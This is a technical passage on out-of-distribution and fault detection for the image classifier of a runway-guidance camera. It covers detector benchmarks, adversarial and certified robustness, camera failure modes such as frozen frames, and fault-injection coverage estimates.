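Scores computed from classifiers also differ in which images they treat as far. Mohseni and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 classifier's softmax outputs gave an AUROC of 92.9% on house numbers and 87.6% on photographs of other objects, the order a person would expect. In Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' tests on a separately trained network, ODIN's AUROC was higher on photographs of other objects than on house numbers.

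### Five kinds of shift in one benchmark

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, built a benchmark called BROAD to test detectors on several kinds of shift at once. The normal images come from ImageNet. Twelve other datasets represent five kinds of shift:

- **Novel classes:** three sets of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 categories.
- **Adversarial inputs:** images altered by two standard attacks, computed against two different networks.
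- **Synthetic images:** pictures of known categories made by two image generators.
- **Corruptions:** blur, noise, snow and excess brightness, each at the highest of five severities.
- **Several labels:** 2,000 photographs that each show at least two known categories, so that no single label is correct.

They computed 17 scores on two networks, without tuning them on any OOD images. The first network was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. The table gives the AUROC of four of the scores on this network. The Mahalanobis distance here is averaged over all the network's layers.

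| AUROC | Novel classes | Adversarial inputs | Synthetic images | Corruptions | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.6% | 58.5% | 64.8% | 78.6% | 71.9% |
| Energy | 95.5% | 59.7% | 65.9% | 83.8% | 71.3% |
| ViM | 95.8% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 79.8% | 68.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 89.2% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 95.6% | 26.1% |

ViM is one of the best scores on novel classes, the shift that most earlier papers tested, but it is little better than chance on adversarial inputs. The Mahalanobis distance is much better on adversarial inputs and corruptions, but it fails badly on images with several labels. Its AUROC there is 26.1%, which means that when a normal image is paired with one that has several labels, the normal image gets the more abnormal score about 74% of the time.

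The extra objects seem to explain this last result, rather than the source of the photographs, which differs from ImageNet's. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested 2,000 other photographs from the same source that each contained only one of the known categories, and the AUROC was 46.7%, close to chance.

Within the average for corruptions, the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC ranged from 99.99% for noise to 86.3% for brightness. Excess brightness also harmed the classifier least. It still labelled 76% of the brightened images correctly, compared with about 42% of the blurred ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues therefore ran a second test that compared only misclassified corrupted images with correctly classified normal ones. ViM's AUROC on corruptions rose from 79.8% to 91.6%, and that of softmax confidence rose from 78.6% to 95.8%. Some of the improvement comes from leaving out difficult normal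 images, which a detector in use would still have to handle.

### From AUROC to a missed detection rate

BROAD reports only AUROC, so to estimate a missed detection rate one has to assume a shape for the score distributions. A common choice is two Gaussians with equal variance. Suppose that normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that OOD scores have mean d and the same standard deviation, and that Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The conversion for ViM on novel classes, whose AUROC before rounding is 95.76%, then goes as follows:

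1. The difference between a random OOD score and a random normal score has mean d and standard deviation √2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2).
2. Since Φ(1.72) is about 0.9576, d = 1.72 × √2 ≈ 2.44.
3. A false alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, because Φ(2.33) is about 0.99.
4. The missed detection rate is Φ(2.33 − 2.44) = Φ(−0.11), or about 46%.

For adversarial inputs, an AUROC of 56.85% gives d ≈ 0.24 and a missed detection rate of Φ(2.08), or about 98%. On this assumption, even the seemingly excellent 95.8% in the table corresponds to missing nearly half of the novel objects.

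The assumption agrees reasonably well with Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' measurements of ODIN at a 5% false alarm rate. It predicts a missed detection rate of 4.5% on photographs of other objects, where they measured 4.3%, and 44% on house numbers, where they measured 50.9%. However, two cases from one detector are weak support.

The result also depends on the assumption of equal variance. If the OOD scores have twice the standard deviation of the in-distribution scores, the same AUROC of 95.76% means the detector misses 22% of OOD images at a 1% false alarm rate. If they have half the standard deviation, it misses 79%. The converted figures show roughly what an AUROC means in practice, but a safety assessment would need a count of missed images at the actual threshold.

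### Combining several scores

If different scores miss different shifts, a detector that combines several scores should perform more evenly. Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined them with a Gaussian mixture, a density made by adding several Gaussians together. For the transformer, they computed eight scores for each image and treated them as a point in eight dimensions. They then fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to the points for correctly classified normal images from a set of 45,000 held out from training. The new score is high where this density is low, so it can detect an unusual combination of scores even if each one is ordinary.

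They chose the scores and the number of Gaussians by measuring how well each candidate identified the classifier's errors on normal images, without using any OOD images. This measure was a reasonable guide to performance on the five shifts.

The ensemble's AUROC averaged 84.4% across the five kinds, compared with 77.6% for the best single score. It ranged from 73.3% on images with several labels to 95.0% on novel classes, a spread of 22 percentage points, compared with 39 for ViM and 69 for the Mahalanobis distance. Among the useful single scores, GradNorm, which is computed from the network's gradients, varied least. Its spread was 26 points and its minimum was 65.2%, so the ensemble's improvement over it is smaller.

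The next table converts these results to missed detection rates at 1% false alarms, again assuming equal-variance Gaussian scores. The conversion uses the average AUROC for each kind of shift, so the figures are even rougher.

| Estimated missed detection rate | Novel classes | Adversarial inputs | Synthetic images | Corruptions | Several labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 46% | 98% | 97% | 87% | 95% |
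| Mahalanobis distance | 72% | 79% | 93% | 47% | 99.9% |
| Ensemble | 50% | 84% | 89% | 60% | 93% |

The ensemble avoids the worst failures of its components, but on this estimate it still misses at least half of every kind of shift. It also does somewhat worse than a single score where that score is strong, as the Mahalanobis distance is on corruptions. Computing all eight scores takes 11.5 times as long as running the transformer alone. A version with five faster scores adds only 25% to the running time and has an average AUROC of 82.7%, so it keeps most of the benefit without the slower scores.

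Combining the scores into one number also hides which kind of shift caused an alarm. Jaziri and colleagues found that detectors with a high AUROC gave heavily overlapping scores to different kinds of OOD images. A program trained to identify the kind from the score therefore did much worse than one that only had to detect whether the image was abnormal. An assessor could not estimate the shares wᵢ of different shifts in service from a log of such a detector's alarms. Their alternative, DISC, adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model trained on normal images, and compares the result with the original at several noise levels. It keeps several separate measures of the difference. They report that DISC detects abnormal images at least as well as existing methods and can also identify the kind of shift.

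### How retraining changes the result

On BROAD's second network, the older ResNet-50, the ensemble beat the best single score by only 1.9 points. Some individual scores differed much more between the two networks. On snow, a Mahalanobis distance computed from the first block of layers had an AUROC of 88.7% with ResNet-50 but 7.0% with the transformer, which means that with the transformer, snowy images nearly always scored as more normal than clean ones.

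These networks differ in design, but Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, show that a change in training is enough. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet with different methods. Their eight OOD datasets formed four categories:

- **Near:** new objects that resemble the ImageNet categories.
- **Far:** less similar photographs, such as textures and wild species.
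- **Extreme:** small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing.
- **Synthetic:** artificial images designed to expose particular weaknesses, including responses to sensor failures.

In an analysis of variance by Krumpl and colleagues, the category accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, more than the choice of network (10%) and the choice of detector (7%) combined. When they left out the near category, on which most detectors did poorly, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

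Near shifts were the hardest on average, as expected, but results often varied most between the 56 networks on the extreme and synthetic images, which are supposed to be easy. A detector that easily recognises a handwritten digit as abnormal with one network may do much worse with another network of the same design trained on the same photographs. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the last layers, from which many scores are computed, may discard the simple visual information that makes such images stand out. In support of this, they found that the detector GRAM, which also uses statistics from earlier layers, was notably more stable on these two categories.

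Average detection AUROC tended to rise with a network's accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50, which classifies 76.2% of images correctly, and then declined slightly. One modern training recipe raises accuracy to 80.9%, partly by blending training images together, but it also compresses the features.

This change badly affected ReAct, a detector that limits unusually strong features before computing a score. On photographs of wild species, its "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" rose from 17% with the original network to 89% with the more accurate one. That label has two possible meanings here, but under either one the detector went from fairly good to nearly useless. Detectors that rely on distances or statistical summaries of the features were less affected.

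The study covers new content but not changes in appearance such as fog, and it uses a single network design apart from a small check on four transformers. Krumpl and colleagues also tuned the detectors that have adjustable settings on a validation set that included OOD images, so the results may be somewhat optimistic for shifts that nobody anticipated. The main implication for a runway monitor still holds. If engineers retrain the network, even on the same images and with better accuracy, they need to measure its missed detection rates again, including those for shifts that seem too obvious to miss.

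## Adversarial inputs

An adversary chooses an image because the detector accepts it, whereas a natural condition such as fog is the same whichever detector is running. The missed detection rate on adversarial inputs therefore depends on how well the adversary searches for such images, rather than on how common a kind of image is.

### A search instead of a draw

Suppose that an adversary starts from an abnormal image x, such as a crop with no runway in it, and can turn it into any image in a set T(x). The set might contain every image that differs from x by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour value. The adversary succeeds if at least one image in the set gets past the detector, so the relevant quantity is the worst-case missed detection rate,

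m*(T) = Q(some x′ in T(x) has s(x′) ≤ t).

If the adversary may also leave x unchanged, m* is at least as high as the ordinary missed detection rate, and enlarging the set cannot lower it. The formula contains no term for how often the altered images occur.

Even a crude search can make finding a rare miss nearly certain. If a detector misses 0.1% of the images in T(x), an adversary who tries 5,000 of them at random has a 99.3% chance of finding a miss. A search guided by the detector's score needs far fewer attempts. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial changes take fairly little computation to find but rarely arise by chance unless they are large. For example, if a score is a weighted sum of the 49,152 values in a colour crop of 128 by 128 pixels, a random change typically moves it only 1/222 as far as the most effective change of the same size.

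An experiment that finds missed images gives a lower bound on m*, because a better search might find more. An upper bound requires a proof that the detector flags every image in T(x).

### How the result depends on the allowed set

Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, searched several sets for each detector's worst failures. The normal images were CIFAR-10 photographs, and one source of abnormal images was the house numbers that generative models had failed to flag. The allowed changes were:

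- **Pixels:** a change to each colour value of up to 1% of the brightness range.
- **Geometry:** rotation, shifting, scaling and shearing.
- **Colour:** brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.
- **Generated images:** any picture that a generator trained on house numbers could produce.

The searches used the detectors' scores but no knowledge of how the detectors worked. The table shows three detectors that seemed almost perfect on unmodified house numbers.

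| AUROC | Unmodified | Pixels | Geometry | Colour | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 97.4% | 61.6% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |

ATOM's training included small pixel changes, and CSI's included transformations similar to the geometry and colour changes. Each detector did well on the kind of change it had trained on, but ATOM's advantage on pixel changes did not carry over to generated images.

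For each detector, Yoon and colleagues also recorded the generated image that scored as most normal in their search. At a 5% false alarm rate, an image raises an alarm only if it scores as more abnormal than 9,500 of the 10,000 normal test images. CSI was the best detector, but the search still found a picture of house numbers that scored as more abnormal than only about 6,900 of them. Every detector therefore missed at least one image in this set, so each has a worst-case missed detection rate of 100% if the adversary can use any image in it.

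How close an adversary can get to this worst case depends on what they know. With a copy of the software, they can compute which changes lower the score fastest. Otherwise, they can attack a similar detector and hope that the images also fool the real one. Yoon and colleagues found that this worked better between detectors of similar design, and that two strong detectors built on different principles each caught the worst-case images found for the other.

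### Fooling the model and passing the detector

Many studies test detectors on images altered to fool a classifier, as BROAD does with its adversarial images. The detector may still flag these images, because nobody altered them to fool it as well.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, report a recent example. Their detector combines the slope of the classifier's output f with the slope of the log density of the training images, which they estimate with a diffusion model. In its full form, it computes

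Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x),

where ∇ denotes the slope and Δ the sum of second derivatives. Under mild conditions this expression, known as a Stein operator, averages zero over the training distribution. It responds mainly to shifts in directions that affect the classifier's output.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks on the classifier. The table gives the results for AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, for each limit on how much any colour value can change.

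| AUROC | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 50.2% | 28.4% | 15.6% |
| Energy | 49.0% | 28.9% | 16.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 54.5% | 50.5% | 72.1% |
| TASTE | 47.9% | 65.4% | 86.1% |

When allowed larger changes, the attacks probably made the classifier more confident in its wrong answers, so the softmax and energy scores rated the altered images as more normal than real ones. TASTE improved because larger changes were easier to detect. But an adversary allowed to change each value by up to 8 levels can also change it by only 2, and if that still fools the classifier, TASTE does no better than chance. Its 86.1% is the result for one attack at full strength, not the worst case over all changes of up to 8 levels.

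TASTE had the highest average AUROC across all ten attacks, at 61.4%. On ImageNet, as in BROAD, ViM did much better on ordinary OOD images (94.3%) than on attacks (37.6%). SCOPED, another detector based on a diffusion model, did much better on attacks (78.7%) than on ordinary OOD images (47.9%).

None of these figures limits what an adversary could do by also attacking the detector. If the original image shows a runway, the adversary has to find one change that both corrupts the guidance and gets the image past the detector. Any guidance is wrong when the image shows no runway, so the adversary then only has to get the image past the detector.

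In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) altered abnormal images so that detectors would score them as normal. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a 5% false alarm rate, a detector based on softmax confidence missed 92.6% of the altered images when each pixel value could change by up to 2 levels, and 99.99% when it could change by up to 8.

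Their own detector, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an image and adds different random noise to each. It scores the copies, takes the median, and gives a bonus if the image looks normal and the scores vary little. The amount of noise is adjustable. The table shows missed detection rates at 5% false alarms, averaged over six sets of abnormal images.

| Noise added by ROSS | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
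|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 32.2% | 65.6% | 84.7% | 95.7% |
| 0.05 | 36.1% | 53.2% | 71.1% | 85.4% |
| 0.1 | 45.8% | 58.8% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| 0.25 | 82.1% | 83.0% | 83.7% | 83.9% |

More noise makes the detector less sensitive to an adversary's changes, but also to real differences between images. At the highest noise level, attacks barely increase missed detections because the detector already misses most abnormal images.

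These rates are lower bounds on m*. The attacks targeted the underlying score and did not account for the noise. When Stoica and colleagues attacked the whole of ROSS, its missed detection rate was about 7 percentage points lower. An adversary who knows the whole method can still use the simpler attack, so this result is better evidence that the search for attacks is difficult than that ROSS is safe. Brau and colleagues describe how defences have repeatedly worked against known attacks until someone found a stronger or better-tuned one.

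An adversary might also try to cause false alarms, which could deprive a pilot of guidance during a good approach. When Stoica and colleagues instead altered the normal images by up to 8 levels, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell to 27.9%.

### Certified detectors

A certified detector comes with a proof that covers every image in a stated set, including those that no search has tried. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced one called GOOD, which raises an alarm when a classifier's confidence is low. For a given abnormal image, the proof works as follows:

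1. Replace each colour value with an interval that contains every value the adversary could give it.
2. Compute the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network could produce from these intervals.
3. Use the final intervals to calculate an upper limit on the classifier's confidence.

If this upper limit is low enough to raise an alarm, the detector catches every allowed version of the image. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier received a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of its ten categories. The classifier's confidence was provably below 22.7% for all changes to the photograph of up to 1% of the brightness range. The lowest possible confidence with ten categories is 10%.

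The classifier learns to keep these limits low by training on a large collection of other images. Some of these resemble the normal data, and forcing low confidence on them also lowers confidence on normal images, which makes ordinary detection worse. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore enforced the limit only on the easier images, for example the easiest 80%. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) reports that a later method, ProoD, provides guarantees with almost no loss of accuracy or ordinary detection. The guarantees were still weak for larger changes. According to *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), certified methods could not compete at 8/255 with models trained on adversarial examples, which have no proven guarantees.

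If the proof succeeds for 70% of a set of abnormal test images, the worst-case missed detection rate on that set is at most 30%, however skilled the adversary. But the 70% depends on which images the set contains, so the assessor still has to choose Q when certification replaces the search.

The proof also covers only the stated changes. In a comparison by Yoon and colleagues, GOOD's AUROC on house numbers was 94.3% without changes, 71.4% under small pixel changes, 56.5% under geometric changes and 51.5% on generated images, which is close to chance.

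In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) certify that a detector catches every small change to an input that flips a classifier's correct answer. The proof uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the classifier's outputs can change as its input changes. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and ε is the largest size allowed.

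Suppose that a change of size ε makes the classifier switch from category A to category B. A's output was at least as high as B's before the change, and B leads by some margin q afterwards, so the difference between the two outputs has moved by at least q. A change of size ε can move that difference by at most √2Lε, so q is at most √2Lε. A detector that flags every input with a margin of √2Lε or less must therefore catch every such change, whatever method the adversary used.

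Many normal images have small margins too. The next table gives the false alarm rates on CIFAR-10 for SortNet, a network designed to have a known L. The middle column shows how much each colour value changes if the adversary spreads the total change evenly.

| Size of change covered | Brightness levels, out of 255 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 31.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 58.5% |
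| 1.0 | 4.6 | 95.0% |

The missed detection rate within the stated set is 0 in every row, but the last detector rejects nearly everything. Even these false alarm rates may be too low. Zhang and colleagues flagged every input whose answer SortNet could not certify as stable, and reported 22% false alarms at a size of 0.1. The two rules would be identical with the same constants, so the difference needs an explanation.

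Ordinary networks have no useful known value of L, so the method estimates one near each input. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, it detected every altered image in the test when the alterations had a size of 0.1, with 3.6% false alarms. The proof applied to only 63% of those images. Checking whether it applies requires the original image, which a deployed detector does not have. An adversary can also search the other 37% for changes that evade detection.

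Training on adversarial examples can reduce false alarms. Zhang and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 93.6% for a standard CIFAR-10 network at a size of 0.5, and 32.2% after this training. That network also has no full certificate.

Brau and colleagues stress that a stable output can still be incorrect. If a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate can guarantee that it stays wrong throughout the surrounding set. In a landing system, a known L for the runway extractor would bound how far a small change could move the guidance, but it would not show that the guidance was right to begin with.

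### Safety assessment or security assessment

Aviation regulators separate deliberate interference from equipment failure. For large aeroplanes, EASA's specification CS 25.1309 covers failures, and CS 25.1319 covers "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions". CS 25.1319 requires the applicant to identify and assess the security risks and reduce them where necessary. Engineers follow an industry standard, ED-202A in Europe and DO-326A in the United States, to work out how an attacker could endanger the aircraft, how severe the effects would be and how well the protections would work. They judge the difficulty of an attack by factors such as the access, expertise and equipment it requires, and do not derive a failure rate per flight hour.

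This separation supports leaving adversarial miss rates out of a random-failure calculation. The product λ × m needs a stable frequency λ, which attacks don't have because they depend on people's motives and on which defences they expect. The misses are also not independent, because an image that passes one detector will probably pass every copy of the same software each time the adversary uses it.

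The case for including adversarial inputs is that the mathematics doesn't depend on intent, as Brau and colleagues point out. Electronic noise or image compression can also change an image slightly. If a proof shows that m*(T) is at most 5%, the missed detection rate for those starting images is at most 5% under any random process that stays within T. An engineer could use this bound without knowing how the disturbances are distributed, which no ordinary test permits. The bound would usually be very pessimistic, because random noise seldom resembles the most harmful change.

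The argument for inclusion applies only to certified upper bounds. A rate from an attack experiment is a lower bound on m*, and it does not estimate how often random noise causes a miss. It belongs in the security assessment, as evidence of how easily an adversary could succeed.

Some attacks on a camera do not clearly fit either assessment. For example, someone could lay a pattern on the ground near a runway without touching the aircraft's electronics. ED-202A's definition of an unauthorised electronic interaction excludes physical attacks, and the pattern is not an equipment failure. The pattern would also change part of the image by much more than the small amounts current certificates cover.

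## Sensor faults and lists of failure modes

A camera fault can also spoil images when there is no adversary and nothing unusual in front of the lens. Safety engineers have dealt with faulty electronics for decades. They start from an agreed list of faults, and they do produce a single figure for the share of those faults that a safety mechanism catches.

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists 26 failures of a car's forward camera, including blur, dead pixels, ice and salt corrosion. Ceccarelli and Secci compiled the list by working out how each of the camera's five components (lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor) can fail. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) covers cameras, radar and laser scanners, and provides software that imitates 41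 camera faults. Both works concern cars, but most of these faults could occur on an aircraft too.

### What a single image reveals

Most OOD detectors judge each image separately, so they can catch a fault only if it shows in one image.

Heavy noise is usually detectable. In the BROAD benchmark, the Mahalanobis distance separated it from clean images almost perfectly. Defocus is less consistently detectable. When the runway is close, software might shrink a crop 1,024 pixels wide to 128 pixels, so a blur four pixels wide becomes half a pixel wide and practically disappears. Far out on the approach, the crop needs no shrinking and the same blur may be obvious.

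Dirt on the lens covers a fixed part of the picture. A detector that scores only the runway crop can't respond to the dirt until the runway passes behind it, and one that averages over the whole image may barely respond to a small patch. Aher (2026) notes in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* that a small blemish can hide a pedestrian on the road and leave the statistics of the whole image almost unchanged.

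A stuck value can affect one pixel or all of them. One dead pixel in a 512 by 512 image will rarely change either the guidance or the score. A failed shutter can turn the whole image black or white, which a brightness check catches. However, a detector that flags low likelihood could rate a black frame as exceptionally normal, since generative models assign high likelihood to images of a single colour.

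Dropout can mean that half of a frame is missing, which is easy to see. If no frame arrives at all, the detector has nothing to score and raises no alarm, so a timer is needed to catch the fault.

Bias is a constant error. A colour or brightness offset changes how the image looks, but a camera that has turned slightly in its mounting still takes sharp, well-exposed pictures, with the runway in a slightly different place. Normal flight also produces such pictures when the aircraft is a little to one side, so a frame-by-frame detector would miss the misalignment nearly as often as it accepts normal images. If the system calculates a bearing from the runway's position in the image, one degree of misalignment causes a sideways error of about 97 metres at 3 nautical miles.

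With slow drift, the missed detection rate changes as the fault grows. If the scores are again Gaussian with equal variance and the false alarm rate is 1%, the detector misses 91% of images when the drift has moved the average score by one standard deviation, 50% at 2.33 standard deviations and 5% at 4. Possenti and colleagues call gradual calibration drift particularly insidious because the system keeps operating while its sensors begin to disagree. A detector that adapts to incoming data may do worse here than a fixed one, because it can learn to treat the drift as normal.

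### The frozen frame

Suppose that the camera stops and the software keeps delivering the last good image. That image x is a normal one, drawn from the training distribution P, so the missed detection rate is

P(s(x) ≤ t) = 1 − a,

where a is the false alarm rate. For Balduzzi and colleagues' detector at its lower threshold, this is 96.4%. The AUROC is exactly 0.5, and no choice of score can improve it, because the frozen image has the same distribution as a live one.

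Waiting doesn't help either, because the detector gives the same image the same score every time. If it accepts the first copy, it accepts all of them. In ten seconds of normal flight, which is about 360 metres at 70 knots, the detector would score 60 different images. If their scores were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 89%. In the ten seconds after a freeze, the probability of an alarm is still 3.6%, the same as for a single image. Successive frames are not independent, so 89% is too high, but this detector is still more likely to raise an alarm when the camera works than when it has frozen.

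Comparing each frame with the one before solves the problem almost completely, because two live images are practically never identical. Even if each of the 786,432 values in a colour image had an independent 90% chance of repeating, the chance that all of them repeated would be about 10⁻³⁶⁰⁰⁰. The exceptions are images without variation, such as fully black or overexposed ones.

Carmakers already face this fault in cars that replace mirrors with cameras and screens. Texas Instruments (2023) describes a check that reduces each displayed frame to a short signature and compares successive signatures. The company's display hardware counts consecutive matches and signals a possible freeze when the count passes a limit that the engineer sets. With a limit of three and six frames a second, a freeze would trigger an alarm in about two thirds of a second.

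The comparison cannot detect a stream that arrives late, because every frame is normal and differs from the one before. Possenti and colleagues include this fault, with delays of 1 to 8 frames, or up to 0.8 seconds with their camera. Frame numbers and timestamps can reveal the delay. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams* describes a camera connection with a frame counter for lost or repeated frames, a message counter that exposes a stopped transmission, and a 32-bit checksum for corrupted data. A randomly corrupted message passes a 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion cases. This miss rate follows from the checksum's length, so it is the same whether the camera is viewing a runway, a car park or fog.

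Research on monitors for learned models has mostly ignored changes over time. *TRIM* (2026), which monitors object detection with laser scanners, notes that the earlier monitors it reviews treat each frame in isolation. Some other monitors use successive frames, but they check the model's output. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one that looks for objects that keep appearing and disappearing. A frozen image of a runway would also pass that check, because the detected runway would never disappear.

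Training a monitor on known faults does not fix this if it still looks at one image. Aher trained a network to recognise twelve degradations, such as fog, glare, blur and lens occlusion, and to estimate the severity sᵢ of each from 0 to 1. The network combines them into a health index,

H = Πᵢ (1 − sᵢ)^vᵢ,

with a larger exponent vᵢ for the more dangerous degradations. Lens occlusion has an exponent of 1.84, so a severity of 0.3 gives H = 0.52, which counts as critical. The index did better than an OOD detector built on features of clean images, which suggests that a list of faults is worth using when one exists. But a clean frame that has frozen has a severity near 0 for all twelve, so its health index would be close to 1.

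The frozen frame is also missing from Ceccarelli and Secci's list. Each failure they list results in either "altered image" or "no image", but a frozen frame is an unaltered image from the wrong moment. Their analysis covers only the camera's five components, and a freeze can start outside them, for example in the software that receives the images. An engineer who took their list as complete would have had no reason to check for frozen frames, even though the check takes almost no effort. Ma (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, handles the problem of incomplete lists by claiming less. The monitor covers two declared kinds of change in a surveillance camera's picture, and Ma explicitly does not offer it as a general detector of covered, defocused or moved cameras.

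### One figure from a list of faults

Hardware engineers list the failure modes of a component and give each mode i a failure rate λᵢ and a coverage cᵢ, the probability that the safety mechanism catches that failure. Total coverage is the average weighted by rate,

C = Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ,

and undetected failures occur at the rate Σᵢ λᵢ(1 − cᵢ).

In this example, a camera has three failure modes, and their rates are invented. A timer catches missing images, a checksum catches corrupted data, and only the OOD detector guards against a freeze.

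| Failure mode | Failures per billion hours | Coverage | Undetected per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 500 | 99.9% | 0.5 |
| Corrupted data | 300 | 99% | 3.0 |
| Frozen frame | 200 | 3.6% | 192.8 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **80.4%** | **196.3** |

If comparing successive frames raises coverage of the frozen frame to 99%, total coverage rises to 99.45% and undetected failures fall to 5.5 per billion hours. ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, includes a similar metric for faults that could cause a hazard on their own and sets a target of at least 99% at its strictest level.

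This is the earlier weighted average for listed shifts, with coverage in place of the miss rate and the unlisted share w₀ set to zero. Setting w₀ to zero is a judgement. It is fairly safe for a memory chip, which has few kinds of part and a long service history, but it seems less safe for a whole camera, as the frozen frame shows.

The sum also assumes that faults occur one at a time. Possenti and colleagues describe combinations that behave differently from the individual faults, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses around the crack. Their 38 single camera faults could form 703 pairs, and the software imitates three camera combinations. Because the crack causes the condensation, engineers can't apply their usual defence of the assumption here, which is that two independent rare faults seldom coincide.

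### Measuring coverage by fault injection

Engineers cause faults on purpose to measure coverage, because real faults are too rare to wait for. *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes how to estimate coverage as a probability from the results of such experiments.

An experiment needs a fault and something for the system to do while the fault is present. A broken circuit causes no error if the computer isn't using it, but the same break may be serious under another workload. Arlat and colleagues therefore define coverage over pairs from F × A, where F is the set of faults and A the set of activities. Each experiment uses a pair drawn at random, with the probabilities expected in service. If the mechanism handles N of n faults, the estimated coverage is N/n.

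They applied this to Delta-4, a network of four computers built to keep working when one fails. Their equipment forced up to three pins at a time to 0 or 1 on the 86 chips of one computer's network board, while the computers exchanged messages in various patterns. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or some 70 days in total. In a typical series, 93% of the injected faults caused an error. They left out the rest because a fault that causes no error doesn't test the mechanism.

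In the first version of the system, the network tolerated about 85% of the errors. With better self-checking hardware and several rounds of software repairs, it tolerated all but 18 of 4,019, a coverage of 99.55% (95% confidence interval 99.34% to 99.70%). This small uncertainty in coverage leads to a large uncertainty in how long the network would run before failing. Under the more optimistic of two assumptions about how failures spread, it would last about 2,000 times as long as one computer, but the confidence limits for coverage give a range from 800 to 4,000 times.

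The confidence interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for any difference between the mix of injected faults and the mix that occurs in service. Arlat and colleagues left this for further work, proposing to group the results and allow for how often each group occurs.

In stratified sampling, engineers divide the space of fault and activity pairs into classes, run enough experiments in each, and weight the results by pᵢ, the expected share of class i in service. The estimated miss rate is Σᵢ pᵢ(kᵢ/nᵢ), where kᵢ is the number of misses in nᵢ experiments. Suppose a mechanism misses 1 of 1,000 faults in one class and 50 of 1,000 in another. The raw average is 2.55%, but the same experiments give an estimate of 0.2% if the second class makes up 2% of faults in service and 1.6% if it makes up 30%.

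Confidence limits are harder to compute for such a weighted sum than for a simple count. Cukier, Arlat and Powell (1998), in *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection*, found that a Bayesian method gave much less pessimistic limits than the standard methods, though still more pessimistic than those from simple sampling. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, derived limits without the usual normal approximation, which is doubtful when misses are rare. Neither approach can supply the shares pᵢ. Engineers can estimate these shares for chips because, as *Whose Fault Is It?* notes, different kinds of circuit cell have different known failure rates.

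Research on camera faults is further behind. Ceccarelli and Secci intended to rate the risk of each failure, which requires knowing its probability, but they found no data to support a credible rating. Possenti and colleagues grade most of their faults from mild to extreme, but they have not calibrated these grades against damaged hardware. An engineer could use their software to measure how often a detector misses "severe" lens contamination, but would still not know how dirty real lenses get or how often.

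### Why a coverage figure does not carry over

Popov and Strigini (2010) raise a more basic objection in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*. They consider a component that does the work and a checker that looks for errors in its output, and show that the checker's coverage is undefined until one says which component is being checked. Coverage is therefore not a property of the checker alone, though people commonly speak of it that way.

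For a given input x and a given wrong output y, the checker either catches the error or doesn't. Let d(x, y) be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and let e(x, y) be the probability that the component receives x and produces the wrong output y. Then

coverage = Σ e(x, y) d(x, y) / Σ e(x, y),

where both sums run over all errors. The checker determines d, but the component and its inputs determine e. If a new component makes only errors that the checker misses, coverage is 0, and if it makes only errors that the checker catches, coverage is 1. Popov and Strigini consider these extremes unlikely. Their complaint is that people carry coverage figures from one setting to another without any argument about how large the error might be.

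Improving the component can lower the monitor's coverage, which is the share of errors it catches. Suppose a runway network makes 100 errors per million frames and its monitor catches 90 of them. If engineers retrain the network and remove exactly those 90 errors, coverage falls from 90% to 0, even though the network makes fewer errors and the rate of undetected errors is still 10 per million frames.

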